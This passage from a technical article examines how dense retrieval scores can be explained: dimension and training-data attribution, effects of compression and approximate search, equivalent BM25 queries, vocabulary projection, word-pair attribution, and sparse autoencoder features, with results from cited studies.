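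A dimension can also matter more for one query than for another. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to pick the useful dimensions for each query. Using only 30% of the dimensions raised the nDCG@10 of their smallest retriever on MS MARCO from 0.562 to 0.601. A person could see which dimensions the network had picked but would still not know what any of them stood for. Saxena and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier method of the same type.

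So the axes of a trained retriever are not completely arbitrary, and breaking a score down by dimension may give some information about which numbers matter, but it doesn't explain what those numbers mean. If the first 256 products supplied nearly all of passage A's score, the engineer would still have 256 unnamed products to explain, instead of 1,024.

### Reasons spread over the training data

A retriever that matches "hound" with "dog" learned to do so from its training pairs. Data attribution looks for the reasons there by estimating how a model's output would change if one training example were missing. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. For a retriever trained on 400,000 questions, accounting for one score this way would take 400,000 more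 training runs. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and the effect of one pair can be hard to distinguish from this variation.

Influence functions estimate a training example's effect on a model without retraining it, but it is hard to tell how good the estimates are. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results for language models. On benchmarks where the training examples that support a fact are known, BM25 found those examples better than methods based on the model's internal calculations in some studies and worse in others. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

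The training examples most similar to a query may not be the ones that matter. Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, sorted their training questions into 2,000 topic clusters and trained one retriever on all the clusters and another on nine-tenths of them. On new questions from the missing topics, the first retriever had an MRR@10 of 0.338, the second 0.334 and BM25 0.190. The second retriever had learned to handle those topics almost entirely from questions about other things. Citing the training pair most like "renew dog licence" would sound like a convincing explanation, but the score might have been much the same without that pair.

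Developers can at least disclose what data they trained on. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) lists nine sources for about 564,000 of its model's additional training pairs, including 35,206 pairs of duplicate questions from Quora. Outsiders can use such a list to look for gaps or bias in the data, but not to find which pairs raised a particular score.

### Compression, approximate search and new models

A dense retriever compresses every chunk to the same length, so chunks of 50 and 500 tokens both become, for example, 1,024 numbers. As Saxena and colleagues point out, the retriever embeds passages before it receives a query, so the numbers can't emphasise the parts relevant to that query. If passage A covers fees and opening hours as well as renewals, the same numbers represent all three subjects. The score does not show which sentence matched the query, whereas a BM25 score can be traced to particular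 words in the passage. The limited capacity of a single embedding is a separate problem that also limits accuracy.

An embedding may leave out part of a document, because encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. Hofstätter and colleagues found that embedding only the first 512 tokens of long documents gave a recall@100 of 0.556 on one set of queries, slightly below BM25's 0.581. Embedding several parts of each document, up to 4,000 tokens, raised recall to 0.610. A searcher who saw only the first system's results could not tell that it had ignored the rest of each document.

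Many systems then compress the stored embeddings by rounding the numbers or dropping some of them, which affects search more than other uses. Kisako and colleagues found that one model kept 99.5% of its text classification accuracy with 0.01% of the original storage, but needed 1% to keep 96.0% of its retrieval score. Milder compression does little damage on average, but a small rounding error can still swap the order of two passages with nearly equal scores. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) notes that different models are rarely compared under the same compression.

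Approximate search can also miss documents that a full comparison would find. HNSW, a popular method, links each stored embedding to some of its near neighbours and follows the links towards the query, so it examines only a small part of the collection. Hofstätter and colleagues ran the same retriever with HNSW and with a full comparison. On the 2019 test queries, recall@100 fell from 0.610 to 0.561 with HNSW, but on the 2020 queries the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.760 and 0.757. The loss varies between query sets, and a list of results does not show whether the search missed anything.

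If the council replaced its model, it would have to embed its whole collection again, and anything its engineers had learned about dimension 17 would be useless. *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that each training run gives the space a random orientation, so the numbers from two runs are not comparable even if the similarities within each run agree. De Varda and colleagues included two copies of one language model that differed only in the random seed and the order of the training data, yet the copies' best-matching dimensions had an average correlation of 0.30.

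Changing the model also changes the scores. If the new model gives A, B and C scores of 0.66, 0.69 and 0.51, B would overtake A, and a minimum score of 0.7, which A and B used to pass, would exclude all three. Models with similar average quality can still fail on different searches. In tests by Velev and Spitz, pairs of dense models shared about two thirds of their hardest tenth of MS MARCO queries, so changing from one to another would replace about a third of the worst cases.

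### What better records could settle

Much of this is hidden only because nobody kept a record or ran a check. The operator of the council's system could settle several of the open questions:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the encoder read the whole passage? | Log how many tokens it cut off |
| Did rounding change the order? | Score the top passages again with the full embeddings |
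| Did the search skip a closer passage? | Compare this one query with every stored embedding |
| Did a new model change the ranking? | Store the model's version with each result |
| What was the model trained on? | The developer has to publish it |
| Which training pairs raised this score? | Estimates only |
| What did each dimension contribute in meaning? | No record exists to keep |

The last row differs from the others because the retriever never computes the answer. It multiplies and adds numbers, but never produces a statement such as "both texts concern permits for pets" that a program could save. More logging cannot help. A separate explanation method might, but its account would need testing for faithfulness. Attribution to training pairs falls between this row and the others. It has a definite answer, which anyone with enough computing power could approximate by retraining, but no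 organisation could do this for everyday searches.

The full comparison in the third row is too slow to run for every search, but it is fast enough to run for a single disputed result. A patent office or a hospital could therefore use it to find out whether a missing document had scored too low or had never been scored, though it would not explain why a document scored low.

### How far dense rankings depart from keyword rankings

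A dense similarity score gives no reasons, and early measurements suggest that highlighting the words a result shares with the query, as results pages do, would often give a misleading explanation. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) compared the lists returned by the dense retriever DPR and the keyword method BM25. They used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top ranks and runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. On three question sets, the overlap was 0.104 for Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google), 0.078 for SQuAD and 0.170 for TriviaQA.

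They also shuffled the words of each question. BM25 ignores word order, so its results stayed the same, while DPR's got worse. The researchers then trained a second dense retriever to imitate BM25, on 37 million sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, where accuracy is the share of questions with an answer somewhere in the first 20 passages:

| Retriever | Overlap with BM25 | Accuracy, normal questions | Accuracy, shuffled questions |
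|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| DPR | 0.104 | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Dense imitation of BM25 | 0.508 | 60.9% | 60.8% |

DPR beat BM25 even on shuffled questions, so its departure from the keyword ranking was mostly an advantage here. But its eight-point drop on those questions means that word order partly determined its scores, which a list of shared words would not show. The imitation shows that a dense model can learn to behave much like a keyword engine, but its scores are still dot products of unnamed numbers, so they are no easier to interpret.

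Hofstätter and colleagues used about 49,000 MS MARCO queries to measure how often a dense retriever's top result shared no subwords with the query. Subwords are the pieces into which the model splits words. Before any training for retrieval, a pretrained model's top passage shared no subword with the query for 46.5% of queries, and exactly one for another 30.1%. All the results they sampled from these were irrelevant. Training on MS MARCO reduced the figures to 0.33% and 3.75%. With a better training method, only 37 queries shared no subword with the top result, and 2.64% shared one.

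Even in those rare cases, people judged the top passage relevant for 62% of the 37 queries, and for 31% of the 163 such queries from the simpler training method. In the council's example, passage B would be one of the successes. The score does not separate the successes from the failures, so someone has to read the passages to tell them apart.

Recent dense retrievers still return quite different results from BM25. In *SciRet* (2026), a study of search over scientific texts, a dense retriever and BM25 each returned ten passages per query from a small collection. The average Jaccard similarity of the two sets (the number of passages in both divided by the number in either) was 0.213, or between three and four shared passages out of ten. A small collection leaves less room for the lists to differ, so the gap could well be wider in a large one. Highlighted words would then be a poor guide to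 why the dense retriever returned most of its results, including many that BM25 would also have found.

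## Explaining a dense score in words

Highlighting the words a result shares with the query explains a dense ranking badly, so researchers have looked for other ways to explain dense retrieval in words. An equivalent query describes a whole list of results, a vocabulary projection describes a single embedding, and a token-pair attribution describes a single score. These explanations are all post-hoc, so each needs testing for faithfulness. If an explanation is faithful, editing the words it names should change the ranking as it predicts, and no very different explanation should fit the same ranking equally well.

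### A keyword query with the same results

If a different set of words made BM25 return the same passages as a dense retriever, those words would be a readable description of what the dense retriever found. Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, call such a set an equivalent query. In the council's example, the dense retriever ranked A first, B second and C third, whereas BM25 gives B no points for "renew dog licence". Suppose "hound" occurs in 10 of the 1,000 passages, and twice in B. For the query "renew licence hound", BM25 without a stemmer scores A at 6.60, B at 6.27 and C at 3.89, so it ranks these three passages in the same order as the dense retriever.

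A program can't try every combination of words, because ten passages can contain hundreds of different ones. Llordes and colleagues use a best-first search instead:

1. The program takes the neural model's top ten passages and treats the words in them as candidates.
2. It starts from an empty query and makes up to 30 new queries by adding a word or removing one. It prefers to add words that are typical of the top ten passages and to remove uninformative ones.
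3. It runs each new query with BM25 and measures the rank-biased overlap between BM25's top ten and the neural model's.
4. It continues from whichever unexplored query has the highest overlap, even if that means going back to an earlier one.
5. It stops after ten levels and returns the best query it found.

The experiment used MS MARCO with questions from the 2019 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Of the five neural models tested, only ANCE is a dual encoder. The table shows how closely BM25's top ten matched ANCE's, and how good the results were. The greedy search is a simpler version that never revisits an earlier choice.

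| Query given to BM25 | Jaccard similarity | Rank-biased overlap | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.460 |
| Equivalent query, greedy search | 0.311 | 0.224 | 0.551 |
| Equivalent query, best-first search | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.605 |
| (ANCE itself) | 1 | 1 | 0.654 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.499 between two lists of ten means they share six or seven passages, against two or three for the original question. The other four models gave similar figures. Even the best keyword query the program could find missed about a third of ANCE's top ten passages. The method is also an inefficient way to improve keyword search, since the program needs the neural model's results first and then takes about six seconds per question to find a query.

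Some of the queries are informative. For "who formed the commonwealth of independent states", the program found "commonwealth soviet union state form", while a standard method for expanding queries had added "british". For a question about the most popular food in Switzerland, one model's equivalent query contained "vacherin" and another's contained "appenzel", from the names of two cheeses.

However, two lists can match for different reasons, and the experiments compared lists without editing any passages. In the council's example, a second query fits as well as the first. If "extend" occurs in 40 passages, and twice in B, then "renew licence extend" gives A 6.60, B 4.41 and C 3.89, which is again the dense order. The first query implies that B would fall if the council replaced "hound", while the second implies that the word makes no difference. Neither query contains "dog", but the dense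 retriever may still have used it. An engineer would have to edit B and embed it again to find out which query is right, if either is.

An equivalent query may also find a neural model's passages but explain little about their order. With one such query, for a question about durable medical equipment, BM25 returned the same ten passages as the neural model MonoT5 but ranked them very differently, with a rank-biased overlap of only 0.21.

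Each equivalent query covers one search, so it can't predict the results of the next. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* (2024) describes a substitute for the whole model, which combines BM25 with a thesaurus that credits related words as well as identical ones. The thesaurus is learned with the help of a cross-encoder. On MS MARCO, the combined model's scores correlated more closely than plain BM25's with those of every neural model compared, and the gain was larger for models trained on MS MARCO. A fixed thesaurus is easier to test than an equivalent query because it predicts scores for queries that nobody has yet run through the neural model.

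### Projecting an embedding onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection looks for words in the embedding itself. Before developers turned BERT into a retriever, Google had trained it to guess words missing from a text. The last part of the original model, its word-prediction layer, turns a list of numbers into a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 words and pieces of words in its vocabulary:

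P(word i) = exp(vᵢ · g(e)) / Σ exp(vⱼ · g(e))

Here e is the list of numbers, g is a small transformation that BERT learned in its first training, and vᵢ is a list of numbers that represents word i. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Retrievers such as DPR start from BERT but do not use this layer. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) embedded questions and passages with DPR, passed each embedding through BERT's original layer without further training, and listed the words with the highest probabilities.

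For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the top words included "justices" and "nine", the right answer. There was little reason to expect such readable results, because DPR's training had changed the encoder but not the layer, and the layer had never processed an embedding of a whole text. The layer links directions in the embedding space to words, which the embeddings alone do not do. Rotating all the embeddings would leave the scores unchanged but turn the projected words into nonsense.

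To measure the effect, Ram and colleagues took the words that questions in Natural Questions share with the passages that answer them, apart from stopwords and punctuation. They then counted how many of these shared words appear among the top 20 in each projection:

| Model | Top 20 from the question | Top 20 from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, before training for retrieval | 16% | 8% |
| DPR, after training for retrieval | 63% | 53% |

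Within the top 100, DPR's figures rise to 78% and 69%. The passage projections also rank the words that people ask about higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.261 for words shared with the question, against 0.030 for the passage's words in general. Almost 14% of the words in the question projections' top fives were missing from the question but present in the right passage, such as "motown" for a question about a soul record label.

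These figures are compatible with the small overlap between DPR's results and BM25's. A dense retriever can rely on shared words and still rank passages very differently from BM25 by weighting those words in its own way and adding others.

The projections may also explain some failures. DPR could not find the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", although the passage's title contains his name. In the projection of that passage, "michael" ranked low, a problem Ram and colleagues call token amnesia. To see whether this problem generally accompanies failure, they took questions for which BM25 had a correct passage in its top five, and looked up the lowest-ranked word shared by the question and passage in each projection. That word typically ranked much lower when DPR missed the passage than when DPR also had it in its top five. This correlation doesn't show that token amnesia causes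 the failures, because both could come from something else, such as a passage unlike those in DPR's training data.

The researchers then restored the missing words. For each vocabulary entry they computed a vector that the word-prediction layer would turn into that entry. To each text's embedding e they added a sum of the vectors for the text's own words, with more weight for rare words:

e′ = e + λ × (s / |s|)

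Here s is the weighted sum, and λ sets the strength of the addition. The first two result columns below show the percentage of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages. EntityQuestions contains simple questions about named people, places and things. S-MPNet is a stronger dense retriever than DPR.

| Retriever | EntityQuestions | SQuAD | BEIR (nDCG@10, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 42.9 |
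| DPR | 49.7 | 48.9 | 21.4 |
| DPR with words restored | 65.4 | 59.7 | 26.4 |
| S-MPNet | 57.6 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| S-MPNet with words restored | 68.5 | 69.0 | 44.1 |

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the embeddings as the explanation suggested and the results improved. But the formula also gives rare words more weight, as BM25 does. On a development set of EntityQuestions, the full method raised DPR from 50.4% to 65.2%, while a version without the rarity weights reached 57.7%. Part of the gain may therefore come from adding keyword matching to a dense retriever, which tends to help with names regardless of what caused the failure.

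The method does not work for every retriever. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, found related words in the projections of eight embedding models built on large language models, but not in those of many smaller models, including versions of GTE, E5 and Contriever. With one of these smaller models, an engineer would get a list of words with no clear relation to the text.

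Nie and colleagues also tested how much of a model's behaviour the words account for. They replaced each document's embedding with its scores for only the top 1,000 to 3,000 vocabulary entries, then searched with the question's own words and up to 100 more from the question's projection. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check, GritLM's nDCG@10 fell from 0.792 to 0.703, still above BM25's 0.665. Overall, the word scores kept about 80% of the original quality. The words therefore hold much of the information, but a person would have to read at least a thousand weights per document to get all of it, and a printed list of the top 20 shows only a small part.

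In one small example from the same work, the projected words changed along with the scores. "I really enjoyed the movie last night" projected onto words like "movie" and "cinema". Its similarity was 0.821 to a sentence about not enjoying the movie and 0.718 to one about having a great time at a film. When the researchers put an instruction to classify emotions before all three sentences, the top words became "joy" and "happiness". The first similarity fell to 0.814 and the second rose to 0.829, reversing their order.

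Projections have also helped improve embeddings from language models not trained to produce them. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that these embeddings project mostly onto frequent words with little meaning, whatever the text is about. Filtering out the part of the embedding that produces those words improved results on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, by up to 14.1%.

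Still, a word's presence in a projection does not prove that the score depends on it. The retriever multiplies the two embeddings and never compares word lists, so passage A's top 20 words are not enough to calculate its score of 0.84. *PatchLens* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, where researchers call this technique the logit lens. A projection shows information present at one point in the model, but the model may not use it, and the top words may leave out information that the model does use.

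Words can also be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes that all the senses of "bug" share one row of the word-prediction layer, so a high score for "bug" could mean the insect or the software fault. The projections of passages A and C might both contain "dog" and "licence", and a reader would have to guess that one is about pets and the other about software. This is one reason to describe embeddings with learned features instead of words, as *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does.

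The IMRNNs of Saxena and colleagues add a small component that adjusts the embeddings for each query, then use back-projection to find the words that correspond to the adjustment. Saxena and colleagues argue that these words are not a post-hoc explanation, because they correspond directly to the transformation that changed the ranking. However, the method explains only the adjustment, and the original embeddings remain as hard to read as before.

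### Dividing a score among pairs of words

A dense score is harder to divide than a BM25 score, because the effect of a word in one text depends on the other text. "Hound" should help passage B when the query is about dogs, but not when it is about parking. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of the field, conclude that an explanation has to assign the score to pairs of words, one from each text. For passage B's score of 0.81, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

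| Query word | "extend" | "permit" | "hound" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "renew" | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| "dog" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| "licence" | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, show how to compute such a table. A Siamese encoder is a dual encoder that normally uses the same network for both texts. Their method extends integrated gradients, an established way of rating the parts of a single input:

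1. Choose a reference text without content, such as a row of padding tokens. Subtract its embedding from every other embedding, so that the reference scores zero against any text.
2. Move from the reference to the real text in small steps, by changing the numbers that represent its tokens a little at a time.
3. At each step, measure how strongly each number in the final embedding responds to a small change in each input number. The average over all steps is a table called an integrated Jacobian, J.
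4. Do the same for the other text, and combine the two. The contribution of input number i in text a and input number j in text b is (a − r)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r)ⱼ, where r is the reference for each text.
5. Add up the contributions that belong to the same pair of tokens.

The contributions add up to the score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. In one example with a score of 0.82, the method correctly linked "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. For the researchers' best model, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005, but only when they began at the ninth layer instead of at the input. The errors for the earliest layers had not begun to shrink after 2,500 steps. By the ninth layer, the numbers at each word's position already contain information from the surrounding words, so a contribution listed under "hound" may come partly from the words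 around it.

The explanation also depends on the choice of layer, because contributions from different layers can add up to the same score but differ in which words raised it. At layer 11, 38% of the contributions were negative, whereas at the output 95% were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" had a negative contribution at the intermediate layers but not at the output layer.

Short lists of the most important pairs can also mislead. On 1,000 test examples, the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To bring the deviation below 5 points, the researchers needed at least 78% of all pairs. For a three-word query and a 100-word passage, that would be at least 234 of the 300 pairs, treating each word as one token.

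The exact version of the method also requires developers to change the model by subtracting the reference, replacing the cosine with a plain dot product and training the model further. The best adjusted model scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with human similarity ratings, against 87.6 for its ordinary version, so the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one a search engine would use. Opitz and colleagues report that a later, approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates well with the exact one. Möller and colleagues also acknowledge that their tables show which pairs matter but not why, so the 0.26 for "dog" and "hound" would not explain how the model came to connect the two words.

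BiLRP, a related method, starts from the embedding and works backwards. At each layer it divides the importance of each number among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the input words. It does this for every dimension of both embeddings and multiplies the results to get a table of scores for word pairs. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) tested it on a model they had trained to count the nouns two sentences have in common, so they knew which pairs should matter. BiLRP's tables had an average similarity of 0.81 to the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for comparing the model's token embeddings and 0.62 for another attribution method.

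They also tested the methods on ordinary sentence pairs. Starting from an empty sentence, they added words in each method's order of importance and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order was the fastest for every model and dataset. This is good evidence that BiLRP picks out important words, but the test does not check its scores for word pairs, because they first added up each word's scores over all the words it was paired with.

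The computation required limits the use of both methods, because they need one backward pass through the network for every embedding dimension of each text. With 768 dimensions, BiLRP took about two minutes per sentence pair on an older graphics processor, and 4,096 dimensions would need more than five times as many passes. A system could store the results for a passage and reuse them for later queries.

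### Checking an explanation by editing the text

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses two common tests of faithfulness. The comprehensiveness test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest, which should change the model's output. The sufficiency test keeps only those words, which should leave the output the same. Some explanations rank pairs of words instead of single words, and five pairs can include up to ten words, so the framework adjusts the lists to make each type of explanation remove the same number of words.

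Replacing a query word throughout a passage with a non-query word of the same length lowers the BM25 score by exactly that word's share. Pair attributions don't have this property. In the invented table, "hound" contributes 0.24 of B's 0.81, but replacing it might lower the score only to 0.74, rather than 0.57, because the rest of the passage may still mention kennels and vaccinations. The table would still divide the original 0.81 correctly, since the division follows a path from a blank text to the full one rather than the replacement of a single word. Deleting words can also leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the change in score.

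Different tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Comprehensiveness measures only whether the top words matter, while infidelity measures how poorly an explanation's weights predict the actual changes in the output. An explanation that picked the right three words but gave them the wrong weights could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second, so two auditors who each reported a different test could reach opposite verdicts.

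Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to explain a similarity score faithfully, and that none gives the only true explanation. They cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that attribution methods have fundamental limits. They recommend treating the results of different methods as separate pieces of evidence. If an equivalent query, a projection and a pair attribution all pointed to "hound" as the reason for B's rank, an engineer would have grounds to suspect that word. The engineer could then replace it and embed the passage again to see whether B's score falls.

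## Breaking embeddings into named features

Words describe an embedding imperfectly, and sparse autoencoders offer another way to describe it. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents an embedding using a few active features out of many thousands, each a direction in the embedding space. If a feature is active mainly for passages about official permits, a person can name it after that topic. They can then describe the match between a query and a passage by the named features they share.

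The method comes from research on language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. If this is right, a single dimension of an embedding is unreadable because it contributes a little to many concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an embedding h into a list z of activations (one number per feature), and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

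z = TopK(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are tables of learned numbers, and b and c are learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt embedding ĥ is a weighted sum of at most k directions, plus c. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings, over a large collection of texts. Because the network can use at most k features for each text, it reconstructs embeddings best by learning directions that recur in many texts.

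Embeddings with two numbers each are enough to show the steps. The query and passage below are the pair from the rotation example, whose score is 0.96. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three features, k is 1, the constants are zero, and a feature's activation is the dot product of the embedding with the feature's direction.

| | Embedding | Feature 1: (1, 0) | Feature 2: (0, 1) | Feature 3: (0.6, 0.8) | Rebuilt embedding |
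|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | **1.00** | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Passage | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.96** | (0.58, 0.77) |

Only feature 3 stays active. The rebuilt passage is slightly wrong, with a loss of 0.078, but the rebuilt score is still 0.96, all from feature 3. Rotating the embeddings and the feature directions together would leave the activations at 1.00 and 0.96, so a feature, unlike a dimension, doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

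Real scores are harder to divide among features because feature directions overlap. If two features have a dot product of 0.6, a query with only the first active and a passage with only the second active could score 0.6 without sharing a feature. With 32 features active on each side, the rebuilt score contains up to 1,024 products of feature pairs, as many as in the dot product of two 1,024-number embeddings. An explanation that lists only the shared features leaves out most of these pairs, though their contributions may be small.

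In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) applied the method to SimLM, a dense retriever whose embeddings have 768 numbers. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the embeddings of about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and 500,000 queries, with k set to 32, 48, 64 or 128. Their version limits the average number of active features to k, so a passage that covers several subjects can have more than k and a simple one fewer.

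### How the features get their names

The autoencoder identifies its features only by number. To name a feature, Park and colleagues collected the 30 passages that activated it most and asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to summarise, in one to eight words, what they had in common. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the strongest features had names such as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "Economic inflation definition and causes".

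A name is therefore one model's summary of a feature's 30 strongest cases, and the feature may be weakly active in thousands of other passages that the summary does not fit. Some features also seem to follow spelling more than meaning, such as "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" and "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards". Features like these are as ambiguous as the words in a vocabulary projection. In the council's example, a feature for every use of "dog" would be active for both the software page and the page about pets.

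Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, used a different method to name features of BGE, another dense retriever. A program first reduced the passages that activated a feature to the tokens responsible, and GPT-4o mini then interpreted those tokens. For a test passage about what divorce lawyers charge, the strongest feature was named "cost, pricing, expenses, rates, income", which fits. The fourth was named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", presumably because the passage mentions courts. For the query "best wr in nfl history", one of the top five features was named "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the naming task rather than American football.

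### What the features leave out

If the features captured everything in an embedding, embeddings rebuilt from them would rank passages exactly as the originals do. Park and colleagues measured how far the rebuilt embeddings fall short of this. They also used an intruder test to check whether each feature stands for one recognisable thing. GPT-4.1 mini saw nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one random passage that does not, and had to pick out the random one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

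| Embeddings | MRR@10 (MS MARCO) | nDCG@10 (TREC 2019) | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.46 (single dimensions) |
| Rebuilt, k = 32 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.859 |
| Rebuilt, k = 48 | 0.338 | 0.624 | 0.829 |
| Rebuilt, k = 64 | 0.347 | 0.640 | 0.808 |
| Rebuilt, k = 128 | 0.371 | 0.664 | 0.764 |

The features are much more coherent than single dimensions, but the rebuilt embeddings lose 20% of the original MRR@10 with 32 active features (k = 32) and 10% with 128. The loss comes from parts of the retriever's behavior that the active features don't capture. The higher setting also makes the features less coherent and gives a person four times as many to read. No single k is obviously right, since an auditor who wants a complete account needs a high k and a searcher who wants a short explanation needs a low one.

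The drop in retrieval quality depends on the retriever and on how the autoencoder is trained. Kang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss that penalises the autoencoder when rebuilding an embedding changes how a query's scores are distributed over its relevant documents. With k at 128, BGE's MRR on MS MARCO fell only from 0.361 to 0.346. In *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) report almost no drop for a small retriever called Qwen3-Embedding, from 0.3049 to 0.3043, also with k at 128.

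These are averages, but a person usually wants to explain one result. An engineer can check a single case by rebuilding the embeddings of the query and the passages and scoring them again. Suppose passage A originally scored 0.84 and passage B scored 0.81, but with the rebuilt embeddings A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.79. The rebuilt scores put B first, so the active features can't explain why the retriever put A first, however sensible their names are. The difference between the original and rebuilt scores, 0.07 for A, measures how much of a score the features leave unexplained.

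### Predicting the ranking from the features

Park and colleagues also tested whether people could use the named features. Before showing people the features, they multiplied each activation by an inverse document frequency like BM25's, to reduce the weight of features that are active almost everywhere. In the passage about the 1960s, this reduced the strongest feature, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", from 4.94 to zero and raised the feature for financial benchmarks from 0.90 to 5.80. The weighted list is more informative, but it no longer shows how strong each feature is in the embedding itself, because SimLM doesn't apply this weighting.

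Six graduate students in machine learning, who had not worked on the research, saw the features of a passage and tried to pick that passage out of ten. They were right for 94.3% of 600 passages. The task was probably easy, because the nine wrong passages were chosen at random from MS MARCO and would seldom be on the same subject.

Given a query, two passages and the features of all three, the students also predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. A passage counted as retrieved if it was in SimLM's top 1,000.

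| Pair of passages | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Both relevant, both retrieved | 90.3% |
| Both relevant, one retrieved | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant one retrieved, a relevant one not | 92.1% |

The last row is the best evidence. A student who ignored the features and picked the more relevant passage would have been wrong nearly every time, so the features must have helped. It is less clear that the names helped, because the students also saw the activations, with the features that a passage shared with the query highlighted. For one query about the weather in Jamaica, the feature "year-round tropical warm humid climate" has an activation of 9.29 in one passage and 3.65 in the other, so a student could have chosen the passage with the higher number without reading the name. A comparison group that worked without the names would have settled the question, but Park and colleagues report none.

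### Searching by feature instead of by word

Features can also replace the embeddings in the search itself. In what Park and colleagues call concept-level sparse retrieval, an inverted index lists the passages in which each feature is active. The score is close to BM25's, with activations in place of word counts:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(i) × F(q, i) × F(d, i)

The sum runs over the features i that are active in both the query and the passage. F(d, i) is the frequency part of BM25, with the passage's total activation as its length, and F(q, i) limits the effect of very high activations in the query. Suppose a feature for renewing official documents is active in 49 of the council's 1,000 passages, so its rarity weight is ln(1000/50), or 3.00. If its activation is 2 in the query and 3 in a passage of average length, it adds 6.21 to the score at the settings used for k = 32. Passage B could also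 receive these points, although its wording is "extend the permit".

| Method | MRR@10 (MS MARCO) | nDCG@10 (TREC 2019) | nDCG@10 (TREC 2020) | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE v2 (a learned sparse retriever) | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 2.60 GB |
| Feature index, k = 32 | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.57 GB |
| Feature index, k = 128 | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 1.27 GB |
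| SimLM, original embeddings | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 26.0 GB |

The feature index is far better than BM25 and far smaller than the dense index. Its advantage over SPLADE is less certain, because Park and colleagues tuned the settings of their formula on the same MS MARCO queries they report results on. On the TREC queries, SPLADE was level with the larger feature index in 2019 and ahead in 2020. Newer versions of SPLADE are also stronger than the one they chose. The clearest gain is on vocabulary mismatch. For 988 of the 6,980 MS MARCO queries, BM25 did not place the passage marked as relevant in its top 1,000. One such query asked about the "womb", and the right passage said "uterus". On these 988 queries, the larger feature index had an MRR@10 of 0.143, SPLADE 0.106 and SimLM 0.185.

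An index like this scores a passage by adding up one share per feature, so a list of the shares accounts for the whole score, as with BM25. But its ranking differs from SimLM's, so a correct explanation of it is little help in understanding what SimLM would have done. The shares are also only as readable as the feature names. And to learn how an edit to a passage would change its activations, an engineer still has to run the encoder and the autoencoder again.

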